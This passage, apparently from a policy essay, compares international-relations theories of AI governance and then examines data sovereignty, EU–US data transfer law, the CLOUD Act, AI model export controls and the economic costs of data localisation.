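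The theory predicts that some AI principles will come to restrain governments even when obeying is against the governments' interests and nobody is forcing them. The prediction would be wrong if governments kept breaking a widely accepted principle without feeling any need to make excuses.

So far, countries have endorsed AI principles much more widely than they have acted on them. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that by March 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice. They also point out that every G20 country endorses fairness in AI. That principle is so vague that it is hard to show that anyone has broken it. The EU took it as a reason to ban some facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity, in the name of social stability.

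In Paris, 62 countries signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign, despite social pressure to join them. According to GIGA, these two countries account for about 40% of the world's AI funding.

Peter Haas gave experts a larger role in his 1992 account of epistemic communities, which are networks of recognised specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Officials turn to these networks when they face a problem they don't understand. The specialists define the problem and the sensible options, and some take official posts. Governments that listen to the same network then adopt similar policies, even if their interests differ.

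AI only partly meets Haas's conditions. Roberts and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether possible threats to human existence should take priority, so officials have no single expert community to consult. Haas's theory is more plausible for narrow technical questions, such as how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. For these questions, it implies that American, Chinese and European testers who read the same research will converge on similar methods. If rival countries still used different methods even though their specialists agreed and had access to officials, power would be the better explanation.

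### Getting a deal past people at home

Robert Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a game that leaders play on two levels at once, against foreign negotiators and with the people at home whose approval they need. He called the set of agreements those people would accept the win-set. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose countries are negotiating a rule on outside audits of AI companies, with strictness measured from 0 to 100. European governments and parliamentarians would accept anything from 40 to 90, and the ruling coalition in Washington anything from 0 to 50, so a deal is possible between 40 and 50. If an election lowers the American maximum to 30, no deal is possible, even though neither side has gained or lost power.

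Putnam saw that a narrow win-set, meaning a small range of agreements that would win approval at home, could help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will reject anything more. It also creates a risk that a leader will sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to get it approved. American treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president who doubts that a treaty would get enough votes has a reason to choose informal pledges instead.

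His theory implies that a country's position on AI rules will change as its governing coalition and lobbies change, even when its standing relative to its rivals stays the same. If positions survived a complete change of coalition, that would suggest domestic politics matters less than he thought.

In a study introduced in *The Geopolitics of Transnational Data Governance* (Gao and Chen, 2025), Yujia He and Ka Zeng compare China and India and argue that the interests of technology companies and investors often lie behind talk of sovereignty. In another, Arun Sukumar and Arindrajit Basu examine why the United States withdrew its proposals on data flows at the World Trade Organization in 2023 and turned to informal agreements. They attribute this largely to rivalry with China, because informal agreements left the United States free to restrict Chinese companies. Putnam's theory would predict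 informal agreements even without this rivalry, so their use doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Control of the hubs

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that states can use economic ties as weapons, which they called "weaponised interdependence". Global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. For example, the banking message service SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after the EU ordered it to.

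The AI supply chain has several hubs, including advanced chips, the machines that make them, and large cloud services. According to GIGA, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan and the Netherlands have restricted exports of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) adds that the United States gave European and Middle Eastern allies incentives to join the restrictions.

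The theory predicts that states with hubs will use them, which suggests that their targets will look for ways around them. Both have happened. China has invested in making its own chips, and GIGA describes Singapore as a favourite destination for Chinese start-ups that want to avoid American sanctions. It would count against the theory if a state left a powerful hub unused throughout a serious dispute.

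Some AI resources do not pass through a hub, and a state cannot cut off a rival's access to model weights that the rival has already downloaded. Srivastava and Bullock observe that Chinese developers kept advancing, partly because open-source sharing let them build on each other's work.

Using a hub also makes diplomacy harder. Roberts and colleagues report that when the UN Security Council first met to discuss AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. The controls might give the United States a way to enforce a future safety agreement, but they also make China less willing to negotiate one.

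### Who writes the standards

Dependency theorists, many of them Latin American, argued from the mid-twentieth century that the terms on which poor countries sold raw materials and bought manufactured goods helped keep them poor. In their view, these countries were not simply at an earlier stage of the development that rich countries had gone through. GIGA describes a similar pattern in AI, which it calls "digital colonialism". Technology companies and major powers draw resources and labour from countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bolivia, while many low- and middle-income countries lack the infrastructure to develop AI themselves.

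Postcolonial writers focus more on who decides what counts as good conduct. Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang argue in the journal of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that colonial powers once imposed "civilizational standards", and that talk of "global best practices" follows the same logic today.

A shared safety standard could entrench the power of those who wrote it, even if nobody intended that. Suppose a standard requires a test that only six laboratories can run, all in rich countries, and they charge everyone the same fee. A company with a billion users would hardly notice the fee, but a start-up in Nairobi would have a much smaller income to pay it from. The start-up might also have to hand its model to a laboratory run by a competitor's government. The test could still be worth having, since a dangerous model would also harm Kenyans if it got out.

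These accounts predict that more countries will join the negotiations while the rules continue to match what the leading companies already do. The Paris summit had over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, compared with about 100 from 30 countries at the first summit, held in Britain in 2023. This wider attendance fits the prediction, which would fail if latecomers also won benefits such as guaranteed access to computing power or testing laboratories, paid for by the countries that have them.

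Cai and Guan think that latecomer governments can adopt the parts of an outside norm that suit them, adapt other parts or write norms of their own. They give the example of African countries that welcomed UNESCO's provisions on training and technology transfer but were wary of clauses that might restrict data flows.

### Chinese scholarship on the governance gap

Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, describes the gap between the AI governance that is needed and what exists as structural, meaning that goodwill alone would not close it. Technology changes within weeks or months while negotiations take years, mistakes are hard to reverse, and rivalry among major powers affects every part of the process.

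Li sets out four paradoxes that result:

- Strict control protects the public but can suppress innovation.
- Risks cross borders, but countries' interests diverge.
- States have good reason to put national security first, but if all of them stretch the term they damage the security they share.
- Countries endorse the same ethical principles and rank them differently.

A realist would recognise the conflict of interests in Li's account, and a constructivist would recognise the disagreement over ethics. The account differs more in how it treats sovereignty. Li considers it legitimate for states to prioritise national security and treats the UN as the most representative forum, but warns that excessive security claims lead to "techno-nationalism" and split supply chains. Ruoxin Su and Dechun Zhang, whose work Gao and Chen introduce, find a similar balance in China's data laws since 2016. They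 call it "adaptive sovereignty", which combines a firm claim to control with selective openness.

Li advises using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms", which implies that limited agreements on shared problems will come first and make wider ones easier. That prediction would be wrong if limited agreements multiplied for years without leading to wider ones.

The Fudan centre has the Shanghai government's support and aims to advance a Chinese approach, so it has a stake in the contest it describes. GIGA has one too, since it urges the EU to keep its lead in AI governance. Cai and Guan define latecomers separately for each field, so a country can be behind in one and ahead in another. China often presents itself as a voice for developing countries, but it is one of the two leading producers of AI models.

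### When the capabilities belong to companies

All these theories have some difficulty with the fact that private companies build the most capable AI. The standard realist reply, which Lieshout quotes from Kenneth Waltz, is that "when the crunch comes", states rewrite the rules for everybody else.

Srivastava and Bullock distinguish three kinds of power that companies and governments both have. Instrumental power is direct influence, such as lobbying. Structural power comes from holding a position that others depend on, such as ownership of scarce computing power. Discursive power shapes what people want and regard as normal. Nvidia, the American chip designer, has a great deal of structural and discursive power. It defines "sovereign AI" as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Its chief executive has told governments that they need sovereign AI,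 and those that take the advice will probably buy Nvidia's chips.

Srivastava and Bullock also separate two meanings of sovereignty. As a legal status, it belongs only to states, so no company can join the UN or sign a peace treaty. As a practice, sovereignty is the work of governing, which states often can't do alone. For example, the EU writes rules to restrain American technology companies while using the same companies to build its "sovereign cloud". Srivastava and Bullock expect states and companies to cooperate and fight at the same time, but they don't expect companies to replace states.

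That is probably true, but almost any relationship between a government and a large company would confirm it. A more testable version is that governments will be most lenient with the companies that are hardest for them to replace. If a government imposed a costly rule on a supplier it could not replace, and enforced it, that would be evidence against this version.

A dispute in 2026 came close to such a test. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the department put the company on a restricted list, according to Li. The state's retaliation fits Waltz's theory. But a theory in which only states matter doesn't account for a private company trying to limit what the world's strongest military could do with its product. The department could turn to rival suppliers, so the case is weak evidence about companies that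 have no substitute.

The difficulty takes a different form in each theory. Realists may count AI models as part of American power, but the models' owners may withhold them. Keohane's institutions would need information that companies hold and governments often lack. Companies also promote norms, and Tallberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that some sign voluntary ethics guidelines while getting around regulation. In Putnam's game, a multinational can lobby in several capitals at once and so help shape more than one country's win-set. The difficulty is smaller for Farrell and Newman, who already assume that private firms run most hubs, but their mechanism works only where the state can make those firms obey.

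### Telling the theories apart

The American refusal to sign in Paris fits both Grieco's theory and Putnam's. A realist like Grieco would say that the United States would not accept shared principles while a rival was catching up. Putnam would point to the new administration. The timing doesn't help us choose between the two explanations, because Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many Americans.

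Realists and Farrell and Newman would both expect chip controls, but they differ over which states would be targeted. Realists expect states to use such measures mainly against dangerous rivals, so if states with hubs also threatened allies in disputes unrelated to security, that would favour Farrell and Newman.

The UN's scientific panel on AI is consistent with both Keohane's theory and Haas's. Keohane's explains it better if the panel mostly helps governments reach deals they already wanted, and Haas's does if the panel's findings change what governments want.

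Realism and institutionalism can be hard to tell apart. In *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*, Logan endorses John Mearsheimer's remark that realism has "swallowed up" institutionalism, because both explain institutions by power and interest. Both theories can explain an AI body that suits its strongest member, but a body that kept shaping behaviour against that member's wishes would be evidence for Keohane's institutionalism.

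Voluntary declarations are the least useful evidence for choosing between these theories. They don't shift the balance of power, need no ratification and redistribute nothing, so realists, Putnam and dependency theorists would all expect many of them. Li found in 2026 that the AI summits had produced mostly voluntary guidelines and statements.

| Theory | Prediction about AI rules | What would count against it | 2025 and 2026 so far |
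|---|---|---|---|
| Realism: relative gains | The US and China refuse deals that help the laggard catch up | The leader gives up part of its lead for nothing in return | Chip controls and the US refusal in Paris fit, but other theories also explain them |
| Realism: security dilemma | Agreement comes first on clearly defensive measures | An early joint limit on models useful for both attack and defence | Li reports that mutual suspicion hampers work on military AI and joint risk assessment, which fits |
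| Liberal institutionalism | States build bodies that share information, and keep them when a strong backer leaves | The bodies collapse when the US withdraws, despite common interests | New UN panel and OECD reporting framework; summits continued after Paris; effect on conduct unclear |
| Constructivism: norms | Principles come to restrain governments even when costly | Governments break accepted principles without excuse | 62 countries signed in Paris; the US and UK resisted the pressure to join |
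| Constructivism: epistemic communities | Governments that consult the same experts adopt similar tests | Experts agree, but methods divide along lines of rivalry | The UN decided to create a scientific panel; too early to judge its influence |
| Two-level games | Positions change with governing coalitions and lobbies | Positions survive a complete change of coalition | The US position changed under a new president, but Chinese competition grew at the same time |
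| Weaponised interdependence | States that control hubs use them as leverage | A powerful hub stays unused throughout a serious dispute | Chip restrictions fit; China is building alternatives |
| Dependency and postcolonial accounts | More countries attend, but rules still suit the leaders | Latecomers win costly concessions, such as access to computing power | Attendance in Paris was much wider; its statement was non-binding |
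| Li Yan's governance gap | Small agreements come first and lead to larger ones | Small agreements multiply and nothing larger follows | Mostly voluntary guidelines; too early to see whether they grow |
| Corporate power | Governments are most lenient with companies they can't replace | A costly rule enforced on an irreplaceable supplier | The US restricted Anthropic, but had other suppliers |

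## What is data sovereignty, how is it enforced, and what does it cost?

Data sovereignty is a state's claim to decide which law governs how people store, use, move and disclose data connected with it. If one state can use its control over chips or cloud services to coerce others, those others have reason to guard what they control themselves, which for most countries includes data.

### Location, privacy and control

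Suppose a Kenyan hospital keeps its patients' records on servers in Nairobi that an American cloud company runs. Data residency is where data are stored, which for these records is Kenya. A Kenyan law requiring the hospital to keep them there would be a data localisation rule, while a law letting them leave on stated conditions, such as a contract with the recipient, would be a transfer rule. Privacy is the patients' interest in who learns about their health, and the Kenyan government could violate it as easily as a foreign one. Kenya's data sovereignty would be at issue if an American court ordered the cloud company to hand over a record from the Nairobi servers.

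Bradshaw (2026), in *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives*, distinguishes where data are stored, who can read them, and who can be compelled to hand them over. A hospital can control who reads a stored file by encrypting it and keeping the only key. Encryption helps less with AI, because a hosted model normally needs a question in readable form to answer it. Who can be compelled to hand over the file depends on which company controls it and which states have power over that company.

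AI sovereignty is a state's capacity to make its own decisions about the data, computing power and models it depends on. If the hospital's diagnostic tool ran on Heron, the invented American model, Kenya could completely control the records and still lose the tool if the company withdrew it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Brussels think tank CEPS, treat AI sovereignty as a matter of degree rather than self-sufficiency.

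### Why states want it

Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and European governments defend control over data transfers as part of that right, so that people keep it when their data moves abroad.

Security is a more common argument. A government that analyses military data on a foreign company's cloud has to worry about who else can see it. Governments also want their own firms to profit from the data their citizens produce. Tanner and colleagues describe a widespread fear of becoming mere consumers of foreign AI. Some governments want models that suit their languages and values. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages, partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias". Taiwan built its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models.

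America's allies have come to care more about freedom from foreign leverage after tariff threats and talk of military force over Greenland. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who was under US sanctions, had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself, but European officials could see that a foreign decision might affect their own email.

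Governments can use the same arguments to tighten control over their own citizens. China's "cyber sovereignty" policy kept out Facebook, Google and Twitter and gave the state far more power over what people could read. Tanner and colleagues suggest asking whether a measure builds domestic capacity while leaving room for competition and compatible systems, or simply discriminates against foreigners. That question helps distinguish industrial policy from protectionism, but not privacy protection from surveillance, since a law that keeps medical records inside a country makes them harder for foreign agencies to get and easier for domestic ones.

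### Claims by peoples and by poorer countries

Indigenous data sovereignty is a people's claim, often against the state, to govern data about its members, lands and culture. First Nations in Canada have used the principles of ownership, control, access and possession since the late 1990s. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

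Ordinary privacy law protects individuals, so it may not cover harm to a group. Members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood samples for what they understood to be research on diabetes. Researchers at Arizona State University also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. Removing names from the samples would not have prevented the harm to the tribe. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 and returning the samples.

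Such groups have something to bargain with, because AI developers need data in languages that are rare online. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered more than 300 hours of recorded speech from volunteers in ten days and used it to build its own speech recognition. It licenses its data on terms meant to benefit Māori. A law that kept those recordings in New Zealand would do little to benefit Māori if the government or an American company could still use them freely.

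Many countries without frontier developers care less about foreign courts than about getting something in return for their data. Tanner and colleagues report that Nigeria and Kenya emphasise local infrastructure and training data, and that many African governments combine national data centres with plans for data to move within the continent. The African free trade area treats such flows as a foundation of a regional economy. India and Brazil have instead built public digital systems for identity or payments, on which local firms can build services. Under its AI plan, Brazil has promised about 23 billion reais through 2028, including for better supercomputers. Strict national localisation could defeat these aims in a small country by cutting its firms off from data and customers in neighbouring countries.

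### The EU's transfer rules

Under the EU's GDPR, personal data can leave the EU if they remain adequately protected. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects data about as well as the EU does. Without one, a company can use safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that bind the recipient. There are a few exceptions, such as for legal claims, but regulators read them narrowly and mainly accept them for occasional transfers.

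Data stored in Europe can still count as transferred abroad if people in another country can access it. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data was protected there to an equivalent standard. The same regulator had fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 over transfers to the United States. Both companies have large European businesses, so they are easier to punish than Clearview AI was.

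Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or agency to hand over data has legal force in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), issued jointly by the EU's data protection regulators, add that a foreign request is never by itself a lawful reason to send data. A company needs both a legal basis for handing over the data and a valid ground for transferring it abroad.

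The EU has extended some of this protection to non-personal data. Since September 2025, its Data Act has required cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from unlawfully accessing such data held in the EU. The companies must also publish which jurisdiction their infrastructure is subject to, which gives customers part of the answer to Bradshaw's question about compulsion.

### The EU-US framework after Latombe

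Transfers to the United States have been the hardest case. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains that in both cases the court found that American surveillance practices fell short of European standards on privacy and redress. The Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023. American companies join it by promising to follow its rules, and Europeans can take complaints about surveillance to a new Data Protection Review Court in the United States.

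Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court refused in September 2025. According to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025), the court held that American protection need only be "substantially equivalent" to European protection.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. According to the summary in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he argues that the review court isn't independent enough and wasn't established by statute. The General Court had looked instead at whether the text creating the review court contained sufficient safeguards. Latombe also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or independent body, whereas the General Court thought later review by a court was enough. Another ground concerns the president's power to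 secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection.

The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). By then the US Supreme Court had upheld, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling was another problem for the framework because the commission enforces companies' promises under it, and the European decision had referred explicitly to the commission's independence. The EDPB asked for a review in July, and the campaigner Max Schrems, whose cases ended the first two arrangements, was preparing another challenge.

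An American official told a conference in November that the ruling had no practical effect on enforcement. A Commission official said it mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. Both officials help run the framework, so their confidence is weak evidence of how judges will rule. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, had called the framework politically fragile before the Supreme Court's decision.

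More than 3,700 organisations take part in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. If judges struck it down because the US Federal Trade Commission has lost its independence, those organisations might switch to standard contractual clauses, which rely on other institutions for enforcement. If the judges objected to American surveillance instead, the clauses would also be at risk, because a contract between two companies can't bind an intelligence agency.

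### China, the United States and India

*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) grades national laws on personal data transfers from 0 (no restrictions) to 6 (official approval for every transfer). China gets a 6, the EU a 4, India a 1 and the United States a 0. The grades cover general privacy laws up to 2024, and all four also have rules that the grades don't include.

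China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical systems, such as power grids, to store personal and "important" data in China. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, widened the controls. The requirements for sending data abroad depend on the kind and amount of data. Under rules from March 2024, a company that does not run critical systems needs no special procedure to send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year. Between 100,000 and 1 million people, it must use an official contract or obtain a certificate. Above 1 million, or for important data, it must pass a government security assessment. The limits for sensitive data are lower.

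Article 36 of the Data Security Law is China's counterpart to Article 48 of the GDPR. It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without approval from the Chinese authorities, whereas a company in Europe can sometimes find a lawful ground for disclosure by itself. The article covers all kinds of data, including factory records and personal messages. A company whose breach has serious consequences can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its licence.

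The United States has no general federal privacy law, and for years it was the leading advocate of free data flows. In April 2025 a Justice Department rule began to restrict transfers of bulk sensitive data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies and people tied to them. The thresholds vary with the kind of data:

| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
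|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometrics | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or personal finances | 10,000 people |

The rule bans the sale of such data to the listed countries. It allows some employment, investment and supplier contracts if the company meets security requirements. The rule still covers data that has been encrypted or stripped of names, because the department fears that a hostile state with enough computing power could identify the people described. It restricts transfers based on whether the foreign country is an adversary, whereas the EU considers how well the country would protect the data.

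India first considered broad localisation, then chose a lighter system. Under its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, data may go anywhere except to countries that the government restricts. Rules of November 2025 let the government name kinds of data that the largest companies must keep in India, and set conditions on making data available to foreign states. Most of the companies' duties were to start 18 months later. Stricter rules for particular industries still apply alongside this general law. For example, since 2018 the central bank has required firms to store payment data only in India.

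### An American warrant for data in Dublin

Suppose FBI agents investigating a fraud want a German user's conversations with Heron. The American company controls the conversations but stores them on its servers near Dublin.

The agents first need a warrant. An independent judge must find probable cause that the account contains evidence of a particular crime. Before 2018 it was unclear whether such a warrant could reach data abroad. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and the dispute was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the Act made the case moot. Providers must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

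The duty applies to companies that offer communications services or remote storage and processing to the public. We assume that Heron's maker is one of them. If an Irish subsidiary holds the records, the American court has to decide from the facts whether the parent controls them.

European law treats the case differently depending on who receives the order. If the agents send it directly to the Irish subsidiary, Article 48 applies, and the subsidiary should generally refer them to the Irish authorities, who can act under a legal assistance treaty. If the agents serve the parent in California, and the parent asks the subsidiary for the file, Article 48 does not apply. But the file would still cross the border, so the subsidiary needs both a legal basis and a ground for the transfer.

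A legal basis for the disclosure is harder to find than a ground for the transfer. According to the EDPB, the user's consent is usually unsuitable, and the company can't rely on its contract with the user. A legal obligation counts if an international agreement gives the order force in Europe. Vital interests might justify disclosure about an abducted child, but not in an ordinary fraud case. That leaves the company's legitimate interests, which are a valid basis only in exceptional circumstances. In an earlier case, the EDPB took the view that a user's rights outweighed a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties. An adequacy decision such as the Data Privacy Framework may cover the transfer itself, depending on the decision's scope.

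The company could therefore face punishment in America for refusing and in Europe for obeying. It can ask the American court to cancel or narrow the warrant. Inside Privacy's *CLOUD Act creates new framework for cross border data access* describes a special procedure for this, which protects only the laws of countries that have an agreement with Washington under the Act. For other countries' laws, the company has to rely on comity, the respect that courts show to foreign law, and the judge weighs both countries' interests. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* acknowledges that such conflicts can happen and says prosecutors could narrow the request, negotiate or use a treaty instead.

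An agreement under the Act would remove most of the conflict. Each country lifts its legal barriers to the other's orders in serious criminal cases, so British police, for example, can send an order directly to an American provider. The first two agreements were with the United Kingdom and Australia. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 but had not concluded it by 2025.

The US Department of Justice insists that the CLOUD Act created no new power and that many other countries claim the same reach. The EU is one example. Since August 2026, its e-evidence rules have let investigators order any provider serving the Union to produce data, wherever the data are stored. Many European officials worry because American companies hold so much of their data. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether the company could guarantee that the United States would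 never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement. The director said no, but added that this had never happened.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with four levels of sovereignty for cloud services used in sensitive government work. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), American providers can't meet its standards because they are subject to the US CLOUD Act. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats on 23 November to counter foreign objections to the CLOUD Act. EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026) adds that the diplomats had until 19 December to raise the matter.

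Buying from a European company would reduce the risk but might not remove it, because American jurisdiction can extend to a foreign provider that does enough business in the United States. A German cloud company with offices and many customers in New York might receive the same warrant.

### From data to models

States now restrict the movement of models too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, but the Trump administration revoked it in May. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration's Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from service. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for voluntary early access to new models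 and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Data localisation does not protect against this. If the hospital in Nairobi had built its diagnostic tool on one of those models, it would have lost the tool for nearly three weeks, even with every patient record stored in Kenya.

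China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

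China's draft therefore restricts the export of models more than the sale of access to them. A foreign customer could keep using a hosted Chinese model but might be unable to get a copy to run locally. Running a local copy would make the customer less dependent. The commerce ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

### Keeping data moving

In 2019 Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust", the idea that governments will let data leave more readily if they trust how it will be handled afterwards. The proposal has no legal force, but it has shaped later work at the G7 and the OECD. In 2022 the OECD's members agreed on principles for government access to personal data held by companies, including a legal basis, limits on purpose, independent oversight and redress. European judges rejected the first two frameworks for transferring data to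 the United States over these same issues. The principles are not binding, and China and India are not OECD members.

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules are a scheme for certifying individual companies rather than countries. A company asks an approved outside body to check its practices against a common list of requirements, and a government regulator can act if the company breaks its promises. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and others set up the forum that runs the scheme in 2022, and certification began in 2025. A certificate can make data transfers easier where national law recognises it, as in Singapore, but it doesn't replace national law. The EU does not treat it as proof of adequate protection.

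Trade agreements can be binding. Members of the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, must allow cross-border data transfers for business and may not require companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business. They can make exceptions for a legitimate public policy goal, provided the measure isn't disguised protectionism and goes no further than necessary. The United States, Mexico and Canada left that exception out of their own ban on localisation. RCEP, an Asian pact that includes China, has similar duties, but each member decides for itself whether an exception is necessary, and other members can't dispute a measure that it says protects its essential security. Because of these exceptions, the RCEP rules restrain China less and were easier for it to accept.

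These arrangements mostly concern commercial transfers. A company holding the Dublin records could have a privacy certificate and operate under a generous trade agreement and still have to decide whether to obey the warrant.

### What restrictions cost

In *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), the OECD and the World Trade Organization estimated what would happen if every economy adopted the same approach to regulating data. They combined a business survey with statistical analysis and a model of world trade. In the model, data rules make trade more expensive, but safeguards also make people more willing to buy from abroad.

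| If every economy did this | World GDP | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked all data flows | −4.5% | −8.5% |
| Dropped all rules on data flows | Nearly −1% | Just over −2% |
| Allowed flows with safeguards | +1.77% | +3.6% |
| Removed existing localisation rules | +0.18% | +0.26% |
| Required local storage and blocked flows in finance, telecoms and computing services | −0.5% | Nearly −1% |

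Most of the cost of data localisation comes from banning the transfer of data abroad. Blocking all cross-border data flows would cost about $5 trillion a year, based on the size of the world economy in 2024, though few governments propose this. Requiring a copy to be stored at home, while still letting data leave, would cost less than 0.1% of world GDP even if every country did it.

Poorer countries would gain the most from openness with safeguards, which would raise GDP in low and lower-middle income economies by more than 4%. Richer countries would lose the most if all rules disappeared, because trust would fall. A split into rival geopolitical blocs would lower world GDP by more than 1%, much less than total fragmentation would, partly because data rules are already fragmented.

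These results come from simulations that no experiment could test directly. The finding that deregulation does harm depends on how strongly trust is assumed to increase trade. GDP also leaves out much of what governments hope to gain from sovereignty. If a country spent 0.2% of its income to make foreign blackmail less likely, the model would include the expense but not the benefit of the lower risk.

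Cost estimates from interested parties need more caution. A study commissioned by CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, put the cost of the proposed EU cloud law at €115 billion over ten years, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026). The estimate counts the expense of moving work to other providers and rewriting software. Those costs would be real, but the companies that funded the study are among those that would lose business under the law.

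### Do the data centres follow?

Governments often hope that transfer rules will bring investment. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested whether they do, using records of data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that time, 71 of the countries adopted transfer rules at least as strict as the GDPR. They compared openings before and after each change with those in countries that had not yet tightened their rules or never did.

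Across all countries, tighter rules preceded about 0.7 extra data centres a year, an increase of 21%, but the standard error was nearly 1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The result was clearer in economies whose industries sell mostly to consumers and so handle more personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 centres a year, a third more than before. Countries with below-median GDP gained almost nothing.

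Kässi and Lehdonvirta looked for other explanations. Openings in the two groups of countries had followed similar paths before the laws changed. Cryptocurrency mining centres, which don't handle personal data, showed no response, so a general boom in data centres is unlikely to be the cause. Effects were also larger where rules were stricter. However, the study compared several groups of countries, which makes a chance finding more likely. After a correction for this, the result for consumer-facing economies was no longer statistically significant in the raw data, but it was significant when they limited the influence of extreme values.

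They also explain how a rule can bring in data centres while making computing scarcer. Suppose that remote computing costs p_R per unit, local computing costs more, at p_L, and the law requires a share ω of the work to stay at home. A company then pays an average of

p = p_R + (p_L − p_R)ω.

As ω rises, so does the price, and the company buys less computing in total. Whether it buys more local computing depends on how much more expensive that is than remote computing. The table applies their formula to a hypothetical company that would use 100 units without the rule. Remote computing costs 1, and doubling the amount of computing raises output by about 41%.

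| Local price | Share required at home | Total computing | Local computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 83 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 69 | 28 |
| 6 | 20% | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 40% | 11 | 4 |

A stricter data sovereignty rule reduces total computing use. Local use rises if local computing is moderately more expensive, but it also falls if local computing is very expensive. This fits the finding that large and rich markets attract most of the new data centres, while firms in many smaller countries pay to comply and get little in return.

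The study is better at counting data centres than at measuring a country's independence. Its data are strongest for large commercial operators, so some of the new centres may belong to the same American companies whose power worried the government. Local police and regulators can act on servers moved onto home territory, but the companies remain subject to American warrants. The model also treats all computing as alike, and Kässi and Lehdonvirta acknowledge that a country could bring ordinary data processing home and still rely as much as before on foreign computing for frontier AI.

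### Whether sovereignty reduces dependence

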